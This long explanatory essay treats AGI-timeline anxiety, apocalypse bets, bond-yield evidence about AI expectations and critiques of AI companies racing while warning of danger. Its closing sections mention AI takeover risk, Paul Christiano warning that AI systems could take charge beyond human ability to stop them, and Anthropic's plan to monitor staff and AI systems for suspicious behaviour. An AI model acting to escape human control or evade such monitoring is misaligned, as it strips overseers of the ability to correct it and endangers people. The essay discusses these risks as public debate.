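One critic pointed out that people rightly pay attention to dangers with well under a 50% chance of happening. They avoid smoking although most smokers don't die of lung cancer, and parents protect children from much smaller risks. The critic would ignore a risk only if its probability was well under 1%. Barak replied that he had mentioned seat belts for this reason, and the critic admitted missing that part.

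They could agree because taking a precaution is different from worrying. A driver can fasten a seat belt in a second, and thinking about crashes for the rest of the journey doesn't make the belt work any better.

Deciding which dangers are beyond one's control is harder. Another reader imagined a ship's captain telling the crew, while they could still steer, to concentrate on the 20% chance of missing an iceberg. Barak's rule doesn't apply to that crew because they have some control. An individual has far less influence over AI than a captain has over a ship, but still has some, and so can't use the rule to decide how much attention the risk deserves.

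#### Uncertainty as the burden

Barak repeatedly said that AI's effects were hard to predict. A critic who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that for young people "the uncertainty is not a comfort; it's the heart of the problem." People starting out in a weak economy can at least adjust to it, but young people now have to prepare both for a world where AI changes little and for one where it changes almost everything. Few of them have enough money to hedge against both, and they can't just trust the experts, because the experts disagree.

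Barak expected AI to turn out either well for nearly everyone or badly for nearly everyone. The critic explained that the complaint was about careers and money in the decades before AGI, when some people could do well while others lost their livelihoods. Barak accepted that he had addressed only part of what people worry about, and perhaps not the most important part. He still expected AI to do more good than harm, and hoped voters would insist on sharing the benefits.

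The critic is right that a student can't decide what to study based on a good average outcome, but more worry won't resolve the uncertainty either. Students can limit the harm from that uncertainty by choosing options that are easy to change, which takes some planning but doesn't depend on how they feel about AI.

#### Reassurance from an AI company

Some readers thought Barak, an OpenAI employee, was badly placed to offer comfort. One suspected that AI companies attract unusually optimistic people. Another agreed, but said this made it more striking that many well-informed employees, including Barak, were deeply concerned. A young reader compared Barak to someone on a hill telling a seaside village that it will be fine as a tsunami approaches. Barak replied that no hill is high enough to escape an existential threat, but acknowledged that he was much more financially secure than a student.

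His reply works for extinction, which would kill him too. It doesn't work for unemployment, because he would lose far less than his readers if he were wrong. His job is also a reason to check his optimism against other people's forecasts. He told readers to make their own judgements and to hold companies, including his own, to account.

In May 2026 Barak gave students more specific advice in *AI is a Meteor. Don’t be a Dinosaur*. He urged Harvard's graduating class to use AI as much as they could, including tools that write software, and to make their voices heard about how companies and governments use it. A reader who teaches computer science called the article tone-deaf, writing that students already knew AI mattered and that real expertise would help them find work more than practice at prompting. Barak said he wrote it after a student mentioned that none of his friends outside computer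 science used anything more advanced than basic chat.

Students can follow both kinds of advice. Learning to use a new tool may take a few weeks, which leaves most of a degree for the foundations. Barak had told Mahajan much the same in December. He hoped Mahajan would still go to lectures, because people who read advanced material without working through the basics can think they understand it when they don't.

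### Calm effort and slow projects

Some people who work on AI risk feel that they ought to be frightened. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has met supporters who lose patience with protests, which start small and need many people to cooperate. They hope instead for a viral video, which one person could make in days but which is less likely to achieve much. Elmore's strategy needs three to six years, so some think Elmore isn't taking the danger seriously. Elmore thinks they mistake panic for seriousness, and that people will contribute more over a long campaign if they also live good lives.

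*A cognitive model of pathological worry* helps explain why people who believe that worrying helps find it hard to calm down. Anxious thoughts often begin without any decision to worry, and these people have less reason to resist them. A campaigner who sees fear as part of the job may therefore stay afraid long after the fear has stopped being useful.

Worrying about timelines can do considerable harm. One safety researcher recalled reading a pessimistic essay about AGI at the age of 21 and being burned out for nearly a year afterward. By 24 the researcher was much calmer and found the work rewarding, but took the danger just as seriously. Such accounts tend to come from people who recovered and stayed in the field, so they may understate how many others leave.

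Action may bring some relief. Strad, a recent graduate working in technology, found that writing about AI safety gave a sense of hope and control but could "only do so much". The New Zealand thesis also suggests that people shouldn't count on action to make them less anxious.

Sarah, who writes the blog *Longer Ramblings*, recommends working in the "Fast World", where AI may change everything within a few years, but living in the "Slow World", where there is always more time. Someone who thinks time is running out may see every opportunity as one of the last and spend money or make commitments they later regret. They may also overlook projects that take longer to produce results. They may care less about other people's plans, since it is hard to celebrate a friend's engagement while privately expecting the marriage to last two years.

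Sarah admits that this is a form of denial. A milder version would bring most of the same benefit, because people can plan for a long future without being certain of it. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years can keep one slow project going, such as learning a language or studying a research question with no immediate use, because there is an even chance that they will have time to finish it. The project also gives them something to do that doesn't depend on the latest forecast.

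### When worry has done its job

These arguments suggest a test. Suppose another evening of worry has a probability *a* of prompting an action that the person would not otherwise take. If the action would do *B* units more good than it costs, and the evening costs *C* units in lost sleep, concentration and enjoyment, the worry is worthwhile when

*a* × *B* > *C*.

An evening of worry might give someone who has never thought about losing their job to AI a 30% chance of starting an emergency fund. If the fund is worth 20 units and the evening of worry does 1 unit of harm, the person gains 5 units on average. Once the fund exists, another evening of worry might have only a 1% chance of prompting something as valuable. The average benefit would then be 0.2 units, less than the 1 unit of harm, so the person would do better to stop.

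Actions that a calm person would take anyway are not a benefit of worrying. If a calendar reminder would get someone to review their savings, they don't need anxiety to do it. People can also write down what new evidence would make them reconsider, so they don't have to keep the question in mind. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed a date for reconsidering, although an event, such as several forecasters making large revisions to their forecasts, may be a better prompt.

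People can't always stop worrying when they decide to. *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* reports interviews with people who had completed an online course of therapy. One still thought about climate change often but described a "sober concern" instead of the earlier "doomsday panic". Interviews can't show how well the therapy works, but sober concern is a realistic aim for someone who takes AI risk seriously and whose anxiety is disrupting their life.

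#### A student

A student makes their main decisions at fixed times, such as when they choose courses or apply for jobs. Worrying in the weeks before might lead them to compare subjects, learn to use an AI tool or speak to someone who hires graduates. At other times it rarely changes anything. The 15-year-old who wondered about exams can also ask whether worrying would change what they do. Preparing for exams takes some months of study and keeps many options open, so it is worth doing even if there is a good chance that the exams won't matter. Worrying about that each evening only makes the studying harder.

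#### A safety researcher

A safety researcher already thinks about AI risk all day, so extra worry is unlikely to reveal a danger they have overlooked. Worry could still be useful after a real surprise. METR's November report was a good reason to spend a few days asking whether a two-year project should become a six-month one. If the answer is no, the researcher should go back to work.

Following every forecast for an hour each working day takes about 230 hours a year, or nearly six working weeks. Catching up for one full day every three months takes 32 hours, and between those days colleagues will probably mention any revision large enough to matter.

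#### A civil servant

By Barak's own distinction, a civil servant is a planner at work and should attend to unlikely catastrophes. An official may worry that the government has no plan for sudden mass unemployment. That worry is useful if it leads to a draft law, a measure of job losses that would trigger the law, and a named person who checks the measure every month. The official can then stop thinking about the problem at night because the office is monitoring it.

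If ministers reject the plan, the official may have reason to worry a little longer, in case there is another way to get it adopted, such as a cheaper version or a different department willing to take it on. An official who finds neither can file the draft where the next government will see it and set a date to try again.

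## What bets and bond markets reveal about belief

Calm and anxious people can hold the same view of when AGI will arrive, so their feelings are a poor guide to what they expect. Their statements can mislead too, because people sometimes exaggerate a belief to fit in with a group. Economists therefore look for choices that cost people money if they don't hold the belief they profess, or if the belief is wrong. When the belief is that the world will soon end or change completely, it is useful to study how people choose between money now and money later.

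### An experiment before a predicted apocalypse

Harold Camping, an American Christian radio host, predicted that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011. The saved would rise to heaven, and everyone else would suffer for five months until God destroyed the world. Money received after 21 May should therefore have been worthless to his followers, whether or not they expected to be saved.

Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, tested this in the two weeks before the date. Outside Camping's Bible study in California, they offered members of his Family Radio network a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks. Each participant marked every later amount, up to $500, that they would prefer to the $5. The researchers then drew an amount at random. If the participant had marked it, they received a cheque for that amount that they could cash in four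 weeks. Otherwise they received $5 at once. Because the marks affected which payment a participant got but not its size, nobody could gain by misstating their preference.

For comparison, the researchers made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who hold similar beliefs about Judgment Day but reject attempts to date it.

| | Family Radio members | Adventists |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the analysis | 23 | 29 |
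| Median of the smallest later payment they would accept | $500 | $7 |
| Average | $487 | About $20 |

All but one of Camping's followers turned down every amount below $500. If the Adventists' $7 reflects ordinary impatience, people who expect the world to continue value a dollar in four weeks at about 71 cents today, and $500 in four weeks at $357. Someone who would still rather have $5 today must see less than a 1.4% chance of being able to use the $500, so the typical follower was at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy.

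Each participant's choice had either a 6% or a 50% chance of counting, decided at random. Acting on a false belief was therefore more expensive for the 50% group, but the followers' choices did not differ detectably between the two groups.

The samples were small, about half the people who read the consent form declined to take part, and ethics rules prevented larger offers. Still, the followers' choices are hard to explain without sincere belief. After 21 May passed, some followers proposed new dates on an online forum, usually within a day of the previous one, until Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place.

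The Adventists' answers show why the method would reveal little about belief in near-term AGI. On average they gave Judgment Day about a 40% chance of coming in their lifetimes, yet they chose like anyone else when the wait was four weeks. Suppose someone thinks AGI has an even chance of making money worthless within five years, with the same risk every month. The chance of that happening in the next four weeks is about 1%, so they would want only about five cents more to wait. A useful test would have to ask people to wait for years.

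### Bets on the end of the world

An ordinary bet on human extinction doesn't work, because a pessimist who wins can't collect. Instead, the optimist can pay first, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world doesn't end. If it does, the pessimist has at least had the use of the money.

In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger that AI will kill everyone. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017, *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*). Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

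Doubling money in 13 years requires a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation. Caplan therefore saw the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that level. He thought higher rates were very unlikely, but far more likely than the end of the world.

If Yudkowsky could otherwise earn 2% a year after inflation, the $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030. He would then expect to come out ahead if he put the chance of extinction by 2030 above 35%. But the sum was small, and according to the bet's terms, he was also trying to use Caplan's record of never losing a public bet to save the world.

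Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, made a much larger bet in 2024 with a donor who hoped to win more money for animal welfare. The donor transferred €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he must pay €20,000, adjusted for US consumer price inflation since April 2024, to the donor or an organisation the donor chooses. Doubling the money in about 3.7 years implies a real interest rate of roughly 21% a year.

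The donor put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Colbourn thought AGI would arrive within five years and would then have about a 90% chance of causing doom. If both could earn 5% a year after inflation elsewhere, the bet favors the donor on average when the chance of repayment is above 60%, and Colbourn when it is lower. Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028, so he put the chance of having to repay at slightly over 50%.

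Caplan made another bet in 2026, this time with Colbourn. He paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Winning would double his money in under four years, compared with 13 years in the Yudkowsky bet. Caplan pointed out that since 2017 AI had advanced faster than most people expected, so pessimists should have thought him even more likely to lose.

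### Why a sincere pessimist might refuse

Caplan also said he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years, and that they obviously would if they took their view seriously. But borrowing heavily makes sense only for people who think the end is very likely and very close. Someone who gives extinction by 2030 a 20% chance would expect to repay $400 on average for Caplan's $250, so they should refuse his bet even though they have good reason to treat the risk as an emergency. A pessimist who took the bet would also lose it if AI killed everyone in 2032, despite being right about the danger.

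Spending the money on pleasure also has limited value for a pessimist, who may have only a few years to enjoy it and will get less from each extra holiday or restaurant meal than from the one before. Under the earlier assumptions about borrowing, someone with an even chance of having to repay should borrow only about a tenth of a period's income. Colbourn had a better use for the money, because he thought PauseAI could do much more good with €10,000 in 2024 than with twice as much at the end of 2027.

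The optimist risks not being repaid, since someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save money for later. Colbourn looked for a way to guarantee payment, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable. A third party could have held the repayment in escrow until the bet ended, but one critic noted that anyone who can lock away €20,000 could instead give €10,000 of it to PauseAI and keep the rest. The donor relied on Colbourn's reputation and his altruistic reasons for betting.

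The strongest reason for a pessimist to refuse the bet is that a loan may cost less. Neither would have to be repaid if humanity went extinct. Repaying a €10,000 loan at the end of 2027 would cost about €14,200 at 10% interest, or about €16,700 at 15%, while the bet would cost €20,000 plus inflation. A pessimist who can get either loan should prefer it to the bet, however likely they think extinction is.

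Colbourn replied that banks had refused him a mortgage because his income was small and irregular. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise, and he could lose his collateral if the market fell. He also wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the risk from AGI, and offered to bet up to $250,000.

Some critics disliked this motive because people who bet for publicity may accept terms that their own forecast doesn't justify, so the terms Colbourn accepted are a poor measure of his exact probability. The bet is still some evidence that he is sincere, since he will owe a large sum if he is wrong. Refusing to bet is much weaker evidence of insincerity, because a sincere pessimist might refuse for any of the reasons above.

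### How beliefs could affect interest rates

Investors in government bonds also choose between money now and money later, but they trade far larger sums and don't have to trust a stranger to pay. If many of them expected AGI to transform or end the world soon, their choices should affect the real interest rate, *r*. The standard relation is

*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*.

Here *ρ* is impatience, *h* is the yearly hazard rate of a catastrophe that makes money useless, *g* is the yearly growth in people's spending, and *γ* measures how strongly they want to keep spending smooth over time.

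The formula adds up three reasons a lender values money next year less than money today. They would rather have it sooner (*ρ*), and they may not survive to spend it (*h*). They also expect to be richer by then, so an extra dollar will matter less (*γg*). The interest rate has to compensate them for all three.

With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of catastrophe, the real rate is 3%. Adding a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe raises it to 8%. Growth of 10% with no such risk raises it to 11%. Expecting either a very good or a very bad outcome therefore pushes rates up, so a high rate alone would not show which one investors expected.

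The same reasoning applies to longer loans. If investors think there is a 20% chance of catastrophe within ten years, the ten-year real rate should be about 2.2 percentage points higher than otherwise. A 50% chance should add about 6.9 points.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this relation in *AGI and the EMH* to argue against short timelines. Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that period or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come. The economists considered the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the idea that prices already reflect what investors know, a reasonable starting point. They put a published set of AI timelines into a standard growth model and got rates much higher than the actual rates. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of 0–10 years.

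Their argument depends on growth and interest rates rising together. They found that pattern in historical data, but *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) notes that earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a modest or even negative link. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings many new kinds of goods, for example, an extra dollar may stay valuable even to people who have become much richer, so they would have less reason to borrow against their future wealth.

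Bond prices also reflect an average of investors' beliefs in which wealthy investors count most. Low interest rates are a reason to doubt forecasts of early AGI, but a forecaster with modest savings can't move the bond market, even if they sincerely believe their forecast.

### Bond yields when companies release new AI models

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how rates changed around AI news. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked yields on American government bonds, meaning the yearly return a buyer gets by holding a bond until it is repaid.

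Bond yields fell around the release of AI models, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower about six weeks afterward. The declines began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell.

Yields move every day for other reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi ran two main tests of whether chance could explain the result. In one, they replaced the release dates 5,000 times with random dates from the same year. In the other, they kept the release dates and shifted the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. They also split the releases by whether the median forecast on the website Metaculus for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later around the release. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if the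 releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds they examined.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days before and after | 30 trading days before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 where forecasts moved earlier | Random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 17 where forecasts moved earlier | Shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |
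| 13 where forecasts moved later | Random dates | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| 13 where forecasts moved later | Shifted yields | 100% | 100% |

The evidence is fairly strong for the releases that made AGI look closer, at least over the shorter period. The result doesn't depend on any single release, but removing certain pairs or trios makes it statistically insignificant. One pair of models came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when yields could have fallen for other reasons.

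The fall in yields is puzzling because the standard relation implies that they should rise when AGI looks closer. If that relation is taken literally, the average release reduced either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. With *γ* at 2, either change lowers the interest rate by the same amount. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of hazard. Losing 1.5 points would eliminate most of a normal growth rate of 2%. A 2.9-point drop in hazard would require investors to have started with at least a 2.9% yearly chance of catastrophe or of such abundance that money no longer mattered. Andrews and Farboodi find these sizes surprising and consider the model's assumptions implausible.

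Extinction risk can't be the whole explanation, because the relative price of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds moved around the time of the releases. Extinction would make both kinds of bond equally worthless, so a change in its probability alone would not affect their relative price.

The first version of the study covered AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and also found that yields fell. Marginal Revolution presented it in 2025 under the title *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* and answered "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors may well take the possibility seriously, because AI news moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection to AI. Both readings are compatible with the data, since investors can react to AI without expecting it to raise growth.

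The effect may also depend on the kind of model. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models that anyone can download and modify, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. The two kinds use similar technology, so investors may care about who will profit from it or how it will spread. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. This conflict is a reason to be cautious about the strongest results in the table.

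### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that yields fall because investors expect AI to speed up growth. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending. Official American estimates are that productivity growth 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade would cut revenue by $572 billion, but spending on programmes such as pensions and health care by only $43 billion. The reverse should hold if growth is faster. The government could then repay its debts more easily, so investors would accept a lower yield.

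They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully took it into account, though another passage puts the fall at about 1 point. Across 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by an average of 0.09 points over 15 days. By their main estimate of 0.7 points, investors would need to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.01 points at each release to produce that fall, which is more plausible than the large changes the standard relation requires.

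The explanation depends on Congress not using the extra revenue for spending or tax cuts. Kung and Paron recall that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. Andrews and Farboodi also looked at the price of insurance against an American government default, which should fall if investors think the debt has become safer. It mostly showed no clear change around the releases.

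Yields could also fall because of who gains from AI. Maresca's 2025 model predicted higher rates when households compete for a share of AI, but Maresca has since built another that predicts lower ones. In its main version, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may gain little or lose their wages, so they save more. If this model is right, the 2023 argument from low rates would fail, because low rates would not show that investors expect AGI to be far away.

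### What yields show in late 2026

Rates are higher than when Chow and colleagues wrote. The ten-year yield was about 4.3% early in the year, according to Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026), and reached 5.34% around the start of October, the highest since 2002. On 4 December it was 5.01%, which *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (Vizer, 2026) splits into expected inflation of 2.11% and a real yield of 2.90%. The real yield has risen by 1.05 points from 1.85% a year earlier, while expected inflation has fallen slightly.

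In the standard relation, investors would demand that much more if they expected about one extra point of growth a year, or if they saw an extra 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years. But analysts at the bank ING, cited in The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and the larger part to inflation and government deficits. If the same share applies to the real yield, AI accounts for about 0.2 points of its rise, equivalent to 0.2 points of extra growth a year or an extra 2% chance of catastrophe within ten years.

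AI can also push interest rates up without changing anyone's view of AGI. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise in yields to the bonds that AI companies and governments are selling. When more borrowers compete for the same savings, they must offer higher interest.

Two falls in confidence about AI this autumn gave conflicting evidence about how such confidence affects bond yields. On 15 October yields dropped even though inflation figures were worse than expected, and Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, connected the drop to worries about AI. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, long-term yields hardly moved. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, took this as evidence that deficits were behind the year's rise in yields. Neither episode is conclusive, because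 other news also affects yields over a few days of trading.

A real yield of 2.90% is close to the 3% that the relation gives for an ordinary economy with no risk of catastrophe. If bond investors thought there was a 50% chance that AI would make money worthless within ten years, the yield would be near 10% on the same figures. On the standard model, bond yields still don't reflect the shortest timelines, although Maresca's newer model shows how investors could expect rapid growth without demanding higher rates.

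## Whether expecting AGI soon is compatible with taking its risks seriously

Bets and bond yields are evidence of when people expect AGI. Critics often also accuse people who expect it soon of not really taking its dangers seriously. They say these people claim that AGI is near and could be catastrophic, but act as though one of those claims were false.

To make the charge stick, the accuser has to know what a person who believed both statements would do differently. Suppose another course of action would lower the probability of catastrophe by *d*, the catastrophe would be a loss of *L*, and changing course would cost *C*. The person has good reason to change when

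*d* × *L* > *C*.

The two statements show only that the person thinks *L* is large and the danger close. They may also think that *d* is almost zero, that the alternatives would require too much sacrifice, or that their present work is already the best way to reduce the risk. People also fail to act on beliefs they sincerely hold. Many smokers know that smoking kills, so their smoking doesn't show that they doubt it.

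### Companies that build what they warn about

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. According to its signatories, Anthropic warns that people could lose control of self-improving AI, or that a few people could use it to gain too much power, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff while weakening its pledges, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

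The organisers accept that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. They single out Anthropic because it portrays itself as a safety company. A company that never mentioned the danger could take larger risks without being accused of inconsistency, so the accusation is a poor guide to which company is most dangerous.

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include Holly Elmore, who campaigns for an indefinite pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Both can agree that Anthropic's words and actions conflict but disagree about which should change. Elmore wants the company to stop building, while Verdon presumably objects more to its warnings.

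Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to the first charge. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–25%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes self-improving AI as the company's core business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

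#### Whether a careful developer improves the outcome

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, criticized the company's reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". In his account, they believe that no rival will act as responsibly and that Anthropic therefore has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely.

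The theory depends on the premise that others would build AGI anyway. It also requires that Anthropic be likely enough to build AGI first, and enough safer than its rivals, to make up for any harm it does by joining the race.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if a careless company builds AGI first and 20% if a careful one does. If the careful company has a 40% chance of winning, its presence lowers the overall risk by 4 percentage points. But another strong competitor may make everyone hurry. If that adds 3 points to the risk whoever wins, the careful company still lowers the overall risk by 1 point, but if it adds 5, the company raises the risk by 1 point.

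The result also depends on how much being careful lowers the risk. If the careful company could only lower it from 30% to 27%, its presence would reduce the overall risk by just 1.2 percentage points, and a small acceleration would cancel that out. According to Patel, Paul Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. If he is right, even a careful developer would be taking a very large risk, although it could still be much safer than a careless one.

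Every company can use the same defence by pointing to the others. But a company that believes its own defence should be eager for rules that bind everyone, because those rules would remove its reason to race. Amodei's proposals for a law are consistent with that belief. Lobbying to weaken safety bills would be inconsistent with it, unless the bills were badly designed, so the charge of such lobbying deserves more attention than the general complaint about racing.

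Shareholder pressure is a weaker excuse for Anthropic than for most companies. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The company also has a legal duty to balance profit against its stated purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders could therefore accept lower profits for safety even if other shareholders objected. Anthropic would still have to compete with other companies for staff, customers and computing power.

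#### The dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out conditional commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. Many people understood this as a promise to stop development if the safeguards weren't ready.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with a version that separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now publishes safety goals, grades its own progress towards them, and reports on the risks from its models every three to six months. The company said it made the change because it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest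 requirements alone.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the redesign, gave a much franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing for himself rather than Anthropic. He said the old policy had always allowed for changes if other developers didn't make similar commitments, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. He doubted that such a policy would make any leading company pause for long on its own.

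Karnofsky's main argument is that a unilateral pause would achieve little. He expects that for a long time Anthropic won't be able to show convincingly that the risk is either low or high. In May 2025 the company introduced stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that its models would help someone make a weapon. Nine months later, after a well-funded trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that if it had stopped development on such evidence, most people would have seen it as raising a false alarm.

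Karnofsky also thinks the promise distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down at great cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models were less capable or its safeguards better than they were, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

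The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* warns of a vicious cycle where weaker commitments speed up development, and that gives companies a reason to weaken them again. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks Anthropic's safety policy was never much good because it focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm current systems do. She said the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

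Anthropic could have promised to pause if its main rivals did the same. It would lose nothing by promising if they refused, and the promise could be very valuable if they agreed. Karnofsky doubts they would agree, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see any slowdown as an opportunity. Such companies make the problem harder than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies prefer a joint slowdown to a race. A company that would rather race has no reason to agree to slow down.

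Later events weakened that argument somewhat. In September the heads of the four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, and Anthropic has since postponed part of its next model's training by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else. Endorsements are easy to give and six weeks is short, but both suggest that there were some options between an unconditional promise and no promise.

#### The threshold of November 2026

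The new policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company crosses it by making, or expecting to make, two years' worth of normal progress in one year, if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's wording changed. In October it warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before. It based the November decision on what it expected from future models, and didn't claim that its current models had met the threshold.

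Crossing the threshold did not commit Anthropic to stopping. Its plans include keeping central records of important development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and doing ambitious security research. It recommends more demanding measures to the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The old policy also had a threshold for AI research, and Karnofsky had said in February that declaring that it had been crossed would require a pause or slowdown. He knew this might soon matter, since Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such thresholds within two years. Critics can fairly say that the company dropped its promise shortly before it would have had to keep it.

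But the announcement also fits Karnofsky's claim that companies report danger more honestly when an admission doesn't force them to stop. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to wait for more evidence. It had another reason to be frank in November, because companies face legal trouble if they mislead investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

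Outsiders can't check much of the basis for the decision. METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration, and the company later withheld some of its forecasts because they could help other developers. That reason is consistent with caring about the pace of AI, but withholding the forecasts leaves the public unable to judge whether the company should have announced the threshold earlier.

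Anthropic had answered similar accusations after Coxon resigned. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson says Anthropic has always been open about the dangers, and the company claims "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". This is consistent with the November statement, because a company can be more careful than all its competitors and still be unsafe if the technology is dangerous enough and nobody knows how to control it.

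### Paul Christiano's warning

Christiano combines a very short timeline with great concern. He opened the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years, and told the audience that nothing else he would say mattered more. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. He thought many people would probably die, but that losing human self-determination would be terrible even if they survived.

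*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano compared the three-year risk to a coin flip if companies develop AI as fast as possible. Spread evenly, that would be about 21% a year. On a podcast a week later, he put the risk for the next year at around 10%, allowing for the possibility that developers slow down. The two figures are compatible because he also thinks much of the danger lies beyond the first year. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton spoke at the same event, and in *‘Sock puppets’*, Field (2026) found both men's messages chilling.

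Christiano also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and safety committee. When he joined in September, he wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Someone could accuse him of helping a company he thinks may cause a catastrophe.

Whether the accusation is fair depends on what he can achieve on OpenAI's board. Joining may be among the most useful things a worried person can do if a director can persuade the company to slow down or improve its security, but it may do harm if his presence mainly reassures customers and regulators. His public criticism reduces that risk, since he isn't telling anyone that OpenAI has the problem under control.

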